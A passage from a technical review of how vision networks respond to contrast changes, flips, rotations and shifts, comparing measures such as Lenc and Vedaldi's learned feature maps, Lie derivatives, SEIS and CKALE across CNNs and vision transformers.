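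In the first layer, the second formula multiplies a filter's response to the image by c/100 if the filter's weights sum to zero, because the grey that the formula adds then cancels. The bias stays the same. Suppose two such filters respond to a patch with 10 and 4 and have biases of 0 and 2. Their outputs are 10 and 6 at full contrast but 2 and 2.8 at 20% contrast, so the second filter now has the stronger output. Lowering the contrast can therefore change which pattern a layer appears to detect, as well as how strongly it responds.

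### Which filter responds most as contrast falls

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner measured how often this kind of reversal happens. They showed eight networks the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at eleven contrast levels from 1% to 100%. At each position in the first five convolutional layers, they recorded which filter had the highest activation and calculated how often the same filter was highest at two different contrast levels. They counted only pairs of levels at which the network gave the photograph the same label. The table shows the percentages for five of the networks.

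| Network | Convolutions before first max pooling | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 3 | 94 | 82 | 61 | 84 | 98 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 69 | 59 | 68 | 75 | 78 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 70 | 91 | 63 | 55 | 91 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 77 | 60 | 68 | 62 | 62 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 68 | 60 | 61 | 59 | 59 |

In Inception-v3 and VGG-16, the percentage is lowest in the last convolution before the first max pooling and highest in layer 5. The other two networks with several convolutions before pooling showed the same pattern. All four kept most of their accuracy down to 40% contrast, while the four networks that pool after a single convolution lost accuracy quickly. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner inferred that the layer just before pooling absorbs variation in contrast and stops it from reaching later layers.

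ResNet-50's fifth layer kept the same strongest filter 91% of the time, more often than VGG-16's did, yet ResNet-50 was among the networks whose accuracy fell rapidly. Keeping the same strongest filter in an early layer is evidently not enough to keep the label stable, which counts against a simple version of this account. The measure also ignores the size of the activations and every filter except the strongest, so two layers with the same percentage could have very different activations.

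### Training matters more than the position of pooling

The eight networks had also been trained differently, which could have produced the apparent effect of architecture. In a follow-up, *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019), the same two researchers trained three architectures from scratch under identical conditions, and the differences between them nearly vanished. Having several convolutions before the first pooling step still gave a slight advantage, but the choice of optimisation algorithm mattered more, and training on images of varied contrast mattered most.

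They then took five trained networks and trained them for five more epochs on images with random contrast. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy at 5% contrast rose from 7% to 71%, with no loss at full contrast. This gave them pairs of networks that differed greatly in their tolerance of low contrast but hardly at all in their weights, which had a correlation above 0.999. (The text puts the average difference at about 1% of the typical range of the weights. The table's values, 4 to 25 ten-thousandths against a range on the order of a hundredth, suggest something between 4% and 25%.)

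The weights had changed most in the first few layers. In ResNet-50, the individual filters that changed most were in the 1 × 1 convolutions that end each block, which mix channels without combining neighbouring positions. The activations of those layers also differed most between the two versions. However, the pattern was the same for photographs that the network classified correctly at low contrast and those it got wrong. The researchers found no filter, layer or combination of layers that explained the difference in behaviour.

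The example with two filters suggests why small changes might be enough. At 5% contrast, the image's contribution to a first-layer response is a twentieth of its full-contrast size, so a normally negligible change in a bias could decide which filter responds most. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner did not test this. Their result does show that a large difference in invariance need not have an obvious location in the network, which is a problem for any method that looks for a single responsible layer.

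### Reading contrast from frozen features

A network that tolerates low contrast may still retain information about contrast. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, measured how well 240 trained networks retain this information. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features to decide which of two natural images had the higher contrast. They then gave the classifier pairs in which one image contained a faint striped pattern, and found the lowest pattern contrast at which it could identify that image.

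Repeating this for stripes of different widths gives a contrast sensitivity function, which vision scientists have long measured in people. For black-and-white stripes, people are most sensitive to medium widths and less sensitive to very broad or very fine ones. For coloured stripes, their sensitivity is highest for broad stripes and falls as the stripes get finer. Features from every network architecture produced curves of both shapes, in early layers for some networks and in middle or final layers for others.

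Networks trained to remove noise or to reproduce their input matched the human contrast sensitivity curve better than those trained to recognise objects. This fits an old proposal by Atick and colleagues that human sensitivity comes from the processing needed to analyse retinal images efficiently. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) re-examines that proposal. *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2026) estimated this curve for models that handle both images and text, using the models' behaviour rather than their layers.

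Like a successful inversion, the linear classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A network can label a dog correctly at any contrast while the contrast can still be read from its last layers, so an unchanged label is poor evidence that a change in contrast left the activations unchanged.

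## Learning the map from original to transformed features

When rotating a photograph greatly changes a layer's activations, the layer may have lost information or may have encoded the same information differently. A curve of the distance between the old and new activations can look the same in both cases. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore try to predict the new activations from the old ones. For a transformation g, they estimate a linear map M_g for which φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x) holds as closely as possible over many images x. If one simple map works for all the images, the transformation changed the encoding in a regular way.

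### A flip that only reorders numbers

The first case is HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), where the exact map follows from the design. HOG is a hand-designed image descriptor that researchers used widely before CNNs. It divides an image into small cells, usually 8 × 8 pixels, and records how strong the edges in each cell are in each of several directions. Flipping the image left to right only rearranges these numbers, because the cells trade places and, within each cell, every direction swaps with its mirror image.

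Suppose an image has two cells, and HOG records edges that lean right, stand upright and lean left, in that order. The left cell is (5,1,0) and the right cell is (0,2,3). After a horizontal flip, the left cell is (3,2,0) and the right cell is (0,1,5). The distance between the old and new vectors is about 3.2, half the length of the original, but the flip only reorders the entries, so no information is lost. M_g is therefore a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Rotating by 180° also gives an exact permutation. Rotating by 90° gives only an approximate match, because most versions of HOG use nine directions 20° apart, and 90 is not a multiple of 20.

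### Why the map has to be sparse

Most transformations have no such ready-made answer, so Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a matrix A and a vector b to example images by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(φ(gxᵢ), Aφ(xᵢ) + b) + λR(A),

where ℓ measures the mismatch and R restricts the matrix. In their first test, they predicted a 5 × 5 block of HOG cells in a rotated or resized image from a 9 × 9 block in the original. The matrix has more than a million entries, about 2,500 for each number it predicts. With 1,000 training images, an unrestricted matrix has enough freedom to fit the training examples perfectly, including their accidental patterns, and it did badly on new images. Penalising large entries helped. Allowing only five nonzero entries per row worked best, and only this version recovered the exact permutation for 180°.

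A second restriction uses locality, because a feature at one place in the rotated image should depend only on features near the corresponding place in the original. For a 45° rotation, neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 cells gave the best results. On a 9 × 9 array, this restriction also cut the fitting time from 281 seconds to 13.

To find out whether the remaining errors mattered, they trained a classifier to tell cat faces from dog faces using HOG. They then rotated or resized the test photographs and used the maps to undo the change in the features. At every angle and size, the classifier did almost as well as it had on the unaltered photographs, whereas without the maps it soon failed.

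### Moving positions, then mixing channels

An unrestricted matrix is impractically large for a CNN. AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 activations before pooling, so the matrix would have about 1.9 billion entries. But a flip or rotation acts the same way everywhere in the image, so one rule should work at every position. Lenc and Vedaldi use this in their *transformation layer*. The layer first moves each activation to the position where g would carry it, without changing its channel, and rounds or interpolates if that position falls between grid points. It then mixes the channels with a bank of small learned filters, using the same weights everywhere. With 3 × 3 filters, this takes about 590,000 weights.

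The second step, mixing, is necessary because moving positions is not always enough. In the first section's example with the filters [1,2] and [2,1], mirroring the signal reversed both feature maps and also swapped them, so the mixing step has to do the swap.

One way to train the map is to match the features, as with HOG. The other is to preserve the classification. For this, Lenc and Vedaldi split the network into the layers before the map, φ₁, and the layers after it, φ₂, and froze both. They then fed in transformed photographs and trained only the map, minimising the usual classification loss on the output

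φ₂(M φ₁(g⁻¹x)).

Here the map has to undo the transformation, so the formula contains g⁻¹. This objective ignores any error in the features that doesn't affect the label.

### How well the maps work in AlexNet

AlexNet's top-1 error on unaltered ImageNet validation photographs was 0.43. The table gives its error on transformed photographs, first without a map and then with a map that was placed after a convolutional layer and trained to preserve the classification.

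| Position of the map | Left–right flip | Upside-down flip | Shrinking by √2 | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Convolution 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Convolution 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Convolution 3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Convolution 4 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Convolution 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Turning the photographs upside down raises the error from 0.43 to 0.75. A map after the first layer removes all of this increase, and one after the fifth removes three quarters of it. The results for a 90° rotation are similar. The first layer's success is not very surprising, because it has 290,400 outputs for an image of about 155,000 numbers and so need not lose much information. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are more specialised, and that an exact map may not exist there for transformations absent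 from training.

After a left–right flip, the learned map has almost nothing to correct. The researchers say the same about shrinking, but their figures don't support this, since a map lowers the error from 0.61 to between 0.45 and 0.50.

Lenc and Vedaldi added VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in a longer version of the study, published in 2018. Maps worked well in the early layers of all three networks and worse in fully connected layers. ResNet-50's deeper layers were easier to map than those of the other two, which they attribute to ResNet-50 keeping a finer spatial grid for longer. Moving the positions without mixing the channels badly damaged classification in early layers, as one would expect if the channels needed swapping. For left–right flips, the mixing step gradually became unnecessary in deeper layers.

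### Counting the channels that need no mixing

The mixing filters also show which channels keep their role. Each channel has a row of weights that predicts its new activation from all the old channels. If a channel's new activation depends mainly on its old one, most of the row's weight lies on the channel's own entry. Lenc and Vedaldi measure this by dividing the length of the whole row by its length without that entry. A row of (0.1, 3, 0.2) for the second channel scores about 13, because removing the 3 reduces the row's length from 3.01 to 0.22.

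They then take the channels with the highest scores and replace their rows with ones that only copy the channel, up to a scale factor. The count of invariant channels is the largest number of rows they can replace before the classification gets more than 5% worse than with the full map. As percentages of each layer's channels, the counts are:

| Layer | Left–right flip | Upside-down flip | Shrinking by √2 | 90° rotation |
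|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 99.0 | 43.8 |
| Convolution 2 | 51.2 | 17.6 | 27.0 | 10.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 62.0 | 34.4 | 76.8 | 31.3 |
| Convolution 4 | 89.3 | 32.3 | 98.4 | 26.3 |
| Convolution 5 | 99.6 | 18.4 | 98.4 | 21.9 |

In AlexNet's fifth layer, 255 of the 256 channels are invariant to a left–right flip, but only 47 are invariant to an upside-down flip. The network was trained on mirrored copies of its images but not on upside-down ones, and photographs of most scenes also look natural when mirrored.

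"Invariant" has a looser meaning here than in the first section, because the transformation layer has already moved the activations to their new positions. An invariant channel here detects the same thing before and after the transformation, but in a different place, which is closer to what Quiroga and colleagues call same-equivariance. Shrinking raises the network's error to 0.61 even though 98.4% of the fifth layer's channels are invariant to it, because the later layers still receive the activations in the wrong places.

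The percentage of invariant channels fell between the first and second layers for all four transformations, so invariance did not rise steadily with depth. For the upside-down flip, the percentage was highest in the first layer. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that the pooling between layers can break an invariance that the channels had. The acceptance rule may also contribute, because it depends only on the classification. A channel that the later layers hardly use can therefore count as invariant however much its activations change.

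### Whether the map recovers the features

Lenc and Vedaldi found that a linear, local map from original to transformed features, learned from one set of images, also works on others. The existence of a map proves very little by itself, since any representation that loses no information has a perfect one. An i-RevNet, for example, has one for every transformation.

A map trained for classification has hundreds of thousands of weights and access to the labels, so it might learn to send the later layers anything that produces the right answer. The results for upside-down flips are consistent with this. Sparse maps trained to match the features had smaller feature errors in every layer than the maps trained on labels. The two kinds of map classified about equally well in the first two layers, but the maps trained on labels classified much better from the third layer on.

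Lenc and Vedaldi applied the same idea to pairs of networks, using a *stitching layer*, a learned linear map that feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another. When they stitched another network's early layers to AlexNet's later layers at the fifth convolution, the error was 0.50 if the other network was trained on the same photographs as AlexNet and 0.65 if it was trained to recognise scenes.

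Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, used stitching to test whether maps trained on labels recover the expected features. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on small photographs and, for each layer, a detector that distinguishes the layer's normal activations from unusual ones. The stitched networks were usually accurate, but in most cases the detectors could completely separate the mapped features from normal ones. Sometimes this happened even when the map connected a layer to itself and training started from a map that changed nothing. When similarity was measured by accuracy after stitching, a layer was most similar to itself only 64% of the time. With maps trained to match the features, a layer was always most similar to itself, and when these maps preserved accuracy, the detectors also classified the mapped features as normal.

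Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already suspected something similar, because layers far apart in small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) had required a simple stitching layer so that the method would study the original representations faithfully, but the later results show that a simple layer does not guarantee this. These experiments joined layers instead of undoing flips, so they do not show that AlexNet's maps had the same fault. The early layers were an exception in Balogh and Jelasity's tests too, since an early layer's features stayed normal when the map joined the layer to itself. The first layer's 0.43 is therefore much better evidence of recovered features than the fifth layer's 0.51.

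Two other results suggest that the deeper maps recover something real. Lenc and Vedaldi inverted the mapped features with Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, and the pictures looked better than those made by moving the positions alone, although they were judged only by eye. They also estimated the rotation of cats' heads, using maps trained to match features on photographs without cats. They computed the features once and applied the maps for each candidate angle, instead of rotating the photograph and rerunning the network each time. With third-layer features, the average error was 11.6°, against 13.3° for rerunning the network. With fifth-layer features, it was 13.4° against 10.1°, still far better than the 23.8° from always guessing the same angle. The maps were not trained on class labels or head angles, so they could not have learned a shortcut to the right answer.

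### Mirrored twins

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, explain why the map might be close to a permutation in a CNN as well. A ReLU treats each channel separately, so mixing channels before it generally gives a different result from mixing them after it. For activations of 3 and −2, adding before the ReLU gives ReLU(1) = 1, but adding after it gives 3 + 0 = 3. They prove that if an invertible linear map gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a ReLU, it can only reorder the channels and multiply them by positive numbers. In a network that handles left–right flips in this way at every layer, each channel is the mirror image of either itself or another channel, apart from differences in scale.

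Small CNNs that they trained to give the same output for an image and its mirror image came very close to this pattern. To test larger networks, they flipped every filter of a ResNet-50, reordered the channels to match the original and averaged the two sets of weights. If each channel has an accurate mirrored counterpart, averaging should do little harm. Accuracy fell by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on how the network had been trained, whereas it fell by 20 points when an earlier study merged two separately trained ResNet-50s. Because this test allows only reordering, it has much less freedom than a trained mixing layer to compensate for channels that don't match.

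Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that an equivariant network must be equivariant layer by layer if the function it computes determines its weights, apart from symmetries such as reordering units and apart from inactive units. It is not known whether deep ReLU networks meet this condition. They also fitted linear maps to match the features of original images to those of flipped images, using small fully connected classifiers trained to ignore left–right flips. After the second linear layer, the error was about 5% or 6% of the features' size for left–right flips and about 40% for upside-down flips. The contrast resembles the one in AlexNet's fifth layer, and here the maps were fitted without labels.

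### When no linear map fits

A linear map can fail to fit even when the original features contain all the information needed to compute the transformed ones. Suppose a layer outputs a, b and (a + 2b)², and the transformation swaps a and b. The third output becomes (2a + b)². a and b determine this value, but no weighted sum of the three original outputs equals it for all a and b. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) constructs a representation of this kind that is exactly equivariant to 90° rotations. The best linear fit still left an error of about 0.7, on a scale where randomly paired features give about 1. That paper and *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) both propose measures that avoid fitting the map.

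Losing information in a hidden layer need not affect the network's output. In an example from Bökman and Kahl, the first layer passes on only the first of two inputs, and the second layer multiplies it by zero. Swapping the inputs never changes the output, but no map can predict the hidden activation after the swap, because the first layer has discarded the second input. The AlexNet error that remained after applying the fifth-layer map could therefore come from lost information, a nonlinear re-encoding, or the difficulty of training the map.

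## Measuring equivariance from derivatives and from feature similarity

Three newer measures need no fitted map. The Lie derivative measures how far the features depart from an assumed rule for how they should change. SEIS and CKALE measure how closely the features of the transformed images correspond to the original ones, without assuming such a rule. Studies using these and related measures have reached different conclusions about whether CNNs or vision transformers (ViTs) are more equivariant.

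### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, transform an image by a small amount t, apply a function f, undo the transformation on the output, and take the rate of change at t = 0:

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(t)x)] at t = 0.

Here ρ₁(t) transforms the image, and ρ₂(t) is the change that an equivariant function's output should undergo. This change corresponds to M_g in the earlier sections, but the experimenter chooses it in advance. If f is equivariant, undoing the change always restores the original output, so the derivative is zero.

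Suppose f estimates the horizontal position of a bright spot, and shifting the image by t pixels changes its output from 20 to 20 + 0.9t. Undoing the shift means subtracting t, which leaves 20 − 0.1t, so the Lie derivative is −0.1. If we had assumed that the output should not change, the derivative would be 0.9. The result depends on choosing the right ρ₂. For a classifier the choice is easy, because the class probabilities should stay the same.

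The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. Automatic differentiation computes the derivative exactly, so there is no step size to choose.

Because t can be a fraction of a pixel, the measure covers errors that whole-pixel shifts cannot reveal. Shifting by a whole pixel and then applying a ReLU gives the same result as applying the ReLU first, but the order can matter for a half-pixel shift. If two neighbouring values are −1 and 1, linear interpolation gives 0 at their midpoint, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first turns the values into 0 and 1, and interpolation then gives 0.5.

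### Dividing the error between layers

The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so the error of a whole network is a sum with one term per layer:

L(network) = Σᵢ Jᵢ Lfᵢ.

Lfᵢ is the error that layer i introduces, and Jᵢ is the derivative of the final output with respect to that layer's output, which measures how much later layers amplify or dampen that error. If one layer introduces an error of 0.3 that later layers double, and another contributes −0.5 to the final error, the total is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Gruver and colleagues plot the size of each term, here 0.6 and 0.5, so their plots show where errors arise but not how much they cancel.

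For shifts, much of the error in CNNs came from downsampling and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. In ViTs and in MLP-Mixers, which process patches with fully connected layers instead of attention, the largest share came from initially cutting the image into patches. The rest was spread evenly over the other nonlinear steps, including attention. In ResNet-50, the error was distributed across layers in almost the same way for rotation and scaling as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues concluded that aliasing is a main source of error for all three transformations.

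They also prove how aliasing produces such an error. Let H_nm be the strength of an image's component wave with horizontal frequency n and vertical frequency m. Sampling too coarsely makes a wave of frequency n look like one of a lower frequency, Alias(n). For a shift in the direction (v_x, v_y), the sampling step A has the error

‖L_v A(h)‖² = (2π)² Σ H_nm² [v_x²(Alias(n) − n)² + v_y²(Alias(m) − m)²].

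A wave adds to the equivariance error only if sampling changes its frequency, because a wave with the wrong frequency shifts by the wrong amount when the image moves. Stronger waves and larger changes in frequency add more error. The theorem covers only sampling, but it is relevant to ReLUs because they put sharp corners into smooth signals, which creates fine waves that the grid may be too coarse to represent. The theorem therefore proves that aliasing causes error, but the claim that aliasing is the main cause in trained networks rests on how the error is divided between layers.

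That division depends on the rule assumed for the hidden layers. Suppose one layer computes the horizontal and vertical slopes of the brightness, and the next combines them into a quantity that doesn't depend on direction. Together the two layers are equivariant to rotation. But rotation turns horizontal slopes into vertical ones, so if the experimenter assumes that it only moves activations around the grid, the first layer appears to introduce an error and the second an equal and opposite one. This assumption leaves the total correct but wrongly assigns an error to each layer. Shifts are less likely to mix a CNN's channels, so the results for shifts are more reliable than those for rotation.

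### What 410 classifiers showed

Gruver and colleagues computed the error for 410 trained classifiers, including CNNs, ViTs and Mixers. The more accurate a classifier was, the less its class probabilities changed under small shifts, rotations and shears. They found no significant difference between CNNs and the other architectures at equal accuracy. They also write that ViTs and Mixers are often more translation-equivariant than CNNs after training, which can also be true if the ViTs and Mixers in the collection were often more accurate than the CNNs.

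Confidence may explain part of the link with accuracy. With two classes, the rate of change of a probability p is p(1 − p) times that of the difference between the class scores. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a confident classifier can have a much smaller equivariance error than an uncertain one whose scores are equally sensitive. However, Gruver and colleagues found similar trends when they counted how often the top label changed after a shift of 10 pixels, a measure that does not use the probabilities directly.

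The evidence is weaker for brightness. The appendix text reports no significant correlation between accuracy and the error under brightening, although a figure caption describes a limited improvement in more accurate networks.

The errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on photographs of tissue samples and retinas. The gaps were similar for CNNs and ViTs, so a low error on ImageNet does not guarantee a low error on other datasets for either kind of network.

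A derivative also measures only the effect of very small transformations of an image. If it is exactly zero for every possible image, the function is equivariant to large transformations too, since these are made up of small ones. A small average over a sample of images guarantees much less, because a label might stay the same when an image shifts by one pixel but change when it shifts by three.

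### SEIS: correlating spatial patterns

Lin and colleagues introduced SEIS (Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores) in February 2026 to measure the two properties separately inside a network. They run a batch of images and their transformed copies through the network and put the activations from one layer into two tables, A for the originals and A′ for the copies. Each table has one row per grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel.

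A standard decomposition reduces each table to the main spatial patterns, which together account for 99% of its variance. Canonical correlation analysis then looks for weights w₁ on the first table and v₁ on the second that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. It goes on to find further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If pair i has correlation ρᵢ and there are r pairs, the scores are

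S_equiv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ,

S_inv = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

The first is high if the original spatial patterns can be recovered from the new ones. The second is high only if the same positions carry the same patterns before and after. (The printed formula compares weights on the reduced patterns, whose number can differ between the tables. Lin and colleagues presumably converted the weights back to grid positions first.)

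When several correlations tie, the invariance score depends on which solution the program returns. For example, suppose a transformation swaps the activations at two positions, which vary independently and equally strongly. The weights (1, 0) before and (0, 1) after give a correlation of 1 and a cosine of 0, and so does the reverse pair. With this solution, the layer scores 1 for equivariance and 0 for invariance, as intended. But the sum and the difference of the positions also give correlations of 1, and their weights before and after match apart from sign, so the invariance score would be 1.

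Lin and colleagues checked the measures against known answers by directly shifting, rotating and resizing a layer's activations. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85, while the invariance score dropped sharply. Unrelated activations scored near zero on both.

They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For the test images, they used copies rotated by up to 15°, shifted by up to 5% and resized by up to 10%. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within the first ten epochs.

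Training on images transformed in the same ways raised both equivariance and invariance in the deeper layers, so invariance can increase without reducing equivariance. Equivariance in these layers was about 0.62 with this augmentation and 0.45 without it. Invariance in the deepest layer was 0.41 with it and 0.28 without it. The first experiment had given 0.34 for a network with standard training, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

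The training task also affected the scores. A ResNet-50 trained both to classify photographs and to label every pixel scored higher on both measures at the end of its shared layers than versions trained for only one task. The version trained only to classify scored lowest. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the averaging over positions before classification, which removes any penalty for features in the wrong place.

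To compare architectures, they used networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on Imagenette, a subset with ten easily distinguished classes:

| Network | Equivariance, from first to last layers | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (CNN) | 0.94, falling to 0.51 | Low in the middle, 0.14 at the end |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.44, rising to 0.59, then 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.06 throughout |
| Mixer-B/16 | 0.36, rising to about 0.60 | 0.03, rising to 0.12, then about 0.09 |

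ResNet-101 is much more equivariant than the ViT only in the early layers. By the end, their equivariance differs by only 0.04. CNNs also vary. EfficientNet-B0, a compact CNN, kept relatively high equivariance throughout and reached an invariance of 0.28.

A ViT learns position codes, which are numbers that mark each patch's place in the image. Removing, shuffling or randomising them lowered the ViT's average equivariance from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47. But the network had been trained with the codes, so some of the drop may reflect general disruption.

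### CKALE: comparing relations between images

Schlesinger and colleagues started from a different consequence of equivariance in October 2026. If a layer is equivariant, its features for an image determine its features for the transformed image, and the reverse. Normalised mutual information tests this:

NMI(Y, Y′) = 2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the original features Y, and I(Y; Y′) is how much knowing the transformed features Y′ reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 1 only if Y and Y′ determine each other exactly, so a lower value rules out equivariance.

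They tested this on all 65,536 black-and-white 4 × 4 images, after reducing the filters' outputs to a small set of values. The horizontal Sobel filter detects edges by responding to changes in brightness from left to right. Its NMI was 0.195 for rotations of 90° and 270° and exactly 1 for 180°. Turning an image by 180° moves each response to the opposite position and reverses its sign, so no information is lost. A measure that allowed only for the change in position would report a large error. After a 90° turn, the filter responds to edges that it barely detected before, and the original responses give little information about those edges. A layer with a second Sobel filter for vertical changes could pass this test, because the two filters would exchange roles.

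Mutual information is impractical for real layers, whose activations take a vast number of values. If every image has a unique output, any pairing of outputs is one-to-one, even a random one. With the raw 4 × 4 images, shuffled pairs and correct pairs both shared the full 16 bits of information.

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), and they call the resulting test CKALE (CKA for Learned Equivariance). It compares the relations between images instead of the features themselves. Let K_ij be the dot product of the features of images i and j, after subtracting the average over all images, and let K′ be the same table for the transformed copies. Then

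CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

Suppose three images have the centred features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If the transformation rotates these vectors by 90° in feature space, their dot products stay the same, so K′ equals K and CKA is 1. The same is true of every orthogonal map, which rotates or reflects the features without stretching them. A CKA below 1 therefore proves that the layer is not exactly equivariant under any orthogonal map, but it may still be equivariant under another kind of map. For example, doubling only the first feature gives (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1), which lowers CKA to about 0.91 even though halving that feature recovers the originals.

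The restriction is mild for rotations and flips because any exact linear rule for them becomes orthogonal after a suitable change of coordinates. However, a trained network's features may not be in those coordinates.

A value of 1 doesn't prove equivariance either. With only two images, this formula always gives 1, provided each pair of feature vectors differs, because there is just one relation to compare. More images make the test stricter, but it still covers only the images and transformations in the sample. It also doesn't check that the maps compose correctly. For example, applying the 90° map twice must give the 180° map in an equivariant layer.

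### Rotations that mix channels

Schlesinger and colleagues used CKALE to question both earlier measures. They mainly tested steerable networks, which are guaranteed by design to be equivariant to rotation. When the image rotates, the network's activations can move around the grid and also mix between channels in a prescribed way.

A Lie measure that assumes the wrong change in the output fails on such features. The table shows results for four networks that process sets of points instead of images. Lower values in both columns indicate greater equivariance.

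| Network | Lie measure | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie measure ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network's features hardly respond to the input, so they also hardly respond to rotation. Unlike the LEE of Gruver and colleagues, this version divides the size of the derivative by the size of the output. The equivariant network ranks last because the assumed rule is wrong; with the correct ρ₂, its derivative would be zero. This problem affects hidden layers, where the right rule is usually unknown, but it doesn't undermine the comparison of 410 classifiers, because their class probabilities should stay the same.

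SEIS has a similar weakness because each column of its tables belongs to one channel, and it compares that channel only with itself. Mirroring, for example, swaps the feature maps of the filters [1,2] and [2,1] from the first section. SEIS would compare the first filter's maps before and after mirroring, although the match is in the second filter's map. In tests by Schlesinger and colleagues, SEIS detected features that had only moved around the grid but scored a steerable network's mixed channels as lost information. Because SEIS cannot distinguish channel mixing from loss, some of the decline with depth in ResNet-18 could be mixing rather than loss.

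CKA has the opposite fault, since it can miss real equivariance errors. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by about 115° and computed the true equivariance error of a steerable network, whose correct rule they knew. Keeping only some positions of the feature map, without blurring it first, raised the error from 0.134 to 0.217. Blurring first reduced it to 0.153. CKA was 0.9994, 0.9995 and 0.9989 in the three cases, so it was lowest with blurring, even though blurring removed most of the added error. CKA was between 0.04 and 0.07 for shuffled pairs, so the measure was working. The aliasing changed every feature slightly but left the relations between images almost intact. CKALE is therefore a poor way to check the claim that aliasing causes most of the error in CNNs.

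### Why studies of CNNs and vision transformers disagree

Gruver and colleagues found ViTs at least as equivariant as CNNs, while Lin and colleagues found ResNet-101 far more equivariant in its early layers. Much of this conflict comes from measuring at different points in the network. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) matched individual channels to measure both the inner layers and the final representation of four CNNs, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer. For shifts of 1 to 32 pixels and for quarter turns, the CNNs were more equivariant in the early and middle layers. After the final pooling, however, the ViT had the highest rotation score of all six networks, so a network can evidently reach a stable output without having the most equivariant inner layers. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3, which had the highest rotation scores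 among the CNNs in the inner layers, had the lowest scores after pooling.

A low score inside a ViT might also reflect the limits of the measure. The layer-by-layer theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues does not yet extend to ordinary attention or skip connections, both of which ViTs use. Even where the theorem holds, a layer may be equivariant in a form that SEIS or channel matching cannot detect. Patches make this plausible in ViTs. In a standard image 224 pixels wide, a 5% shift is about 11 pixels, which is less than the 16-pixel width of a ViT-B/16 patch. The shift moves content within patches as well as between them, so much of the change must appear as a different mixture of channels, which SEIS counts as loss. In the early layers of ResNet-101, where positions are only a few pixels apart, the same shift mostly moves activations along the grid, so the comparison probably favours the CNN.

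The error can also depend on where in the network it is measured. In Shahverdi and colleagues' small classifier, the error for left–right flips was about 6% after the second linear layer but 19% one step earlier, just after the first GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Pairs of units can pass a signal through the nonlinearity in two parts, which the next layer recombines.

The size of the shift explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every shift in a given range. When the crop moved by whole pixels, up to six, a plain ViT lost more accuracy than the other transformers. For shifts of up to one pixel, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, it did better than XCiT, Swin and CvT, three transformers that borrow design features from CNNs. A derivative might therefore make a plain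 ViT look better than larger shifts would. But the ViT had 86 million parameters and the others had between 20 and 28 million, and the comparison included no ordinary CNN.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Gruver and colleagues found similar trends with shifts of 10 pixels. They averaged over images and shifts, whereas Michaeli and Soudry looked for the worst shift of each image. A network could keep its label under most shifts and still do badly on Michaeli and Soudry's test.

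The type of transformation seems to matter less. Gruver and colleagues found the same pattern at the output for shifts, rotations and shears. Bruintjes and colleagues found that CNNs were the most equivariant in the inner layers for both shifts and rotations.

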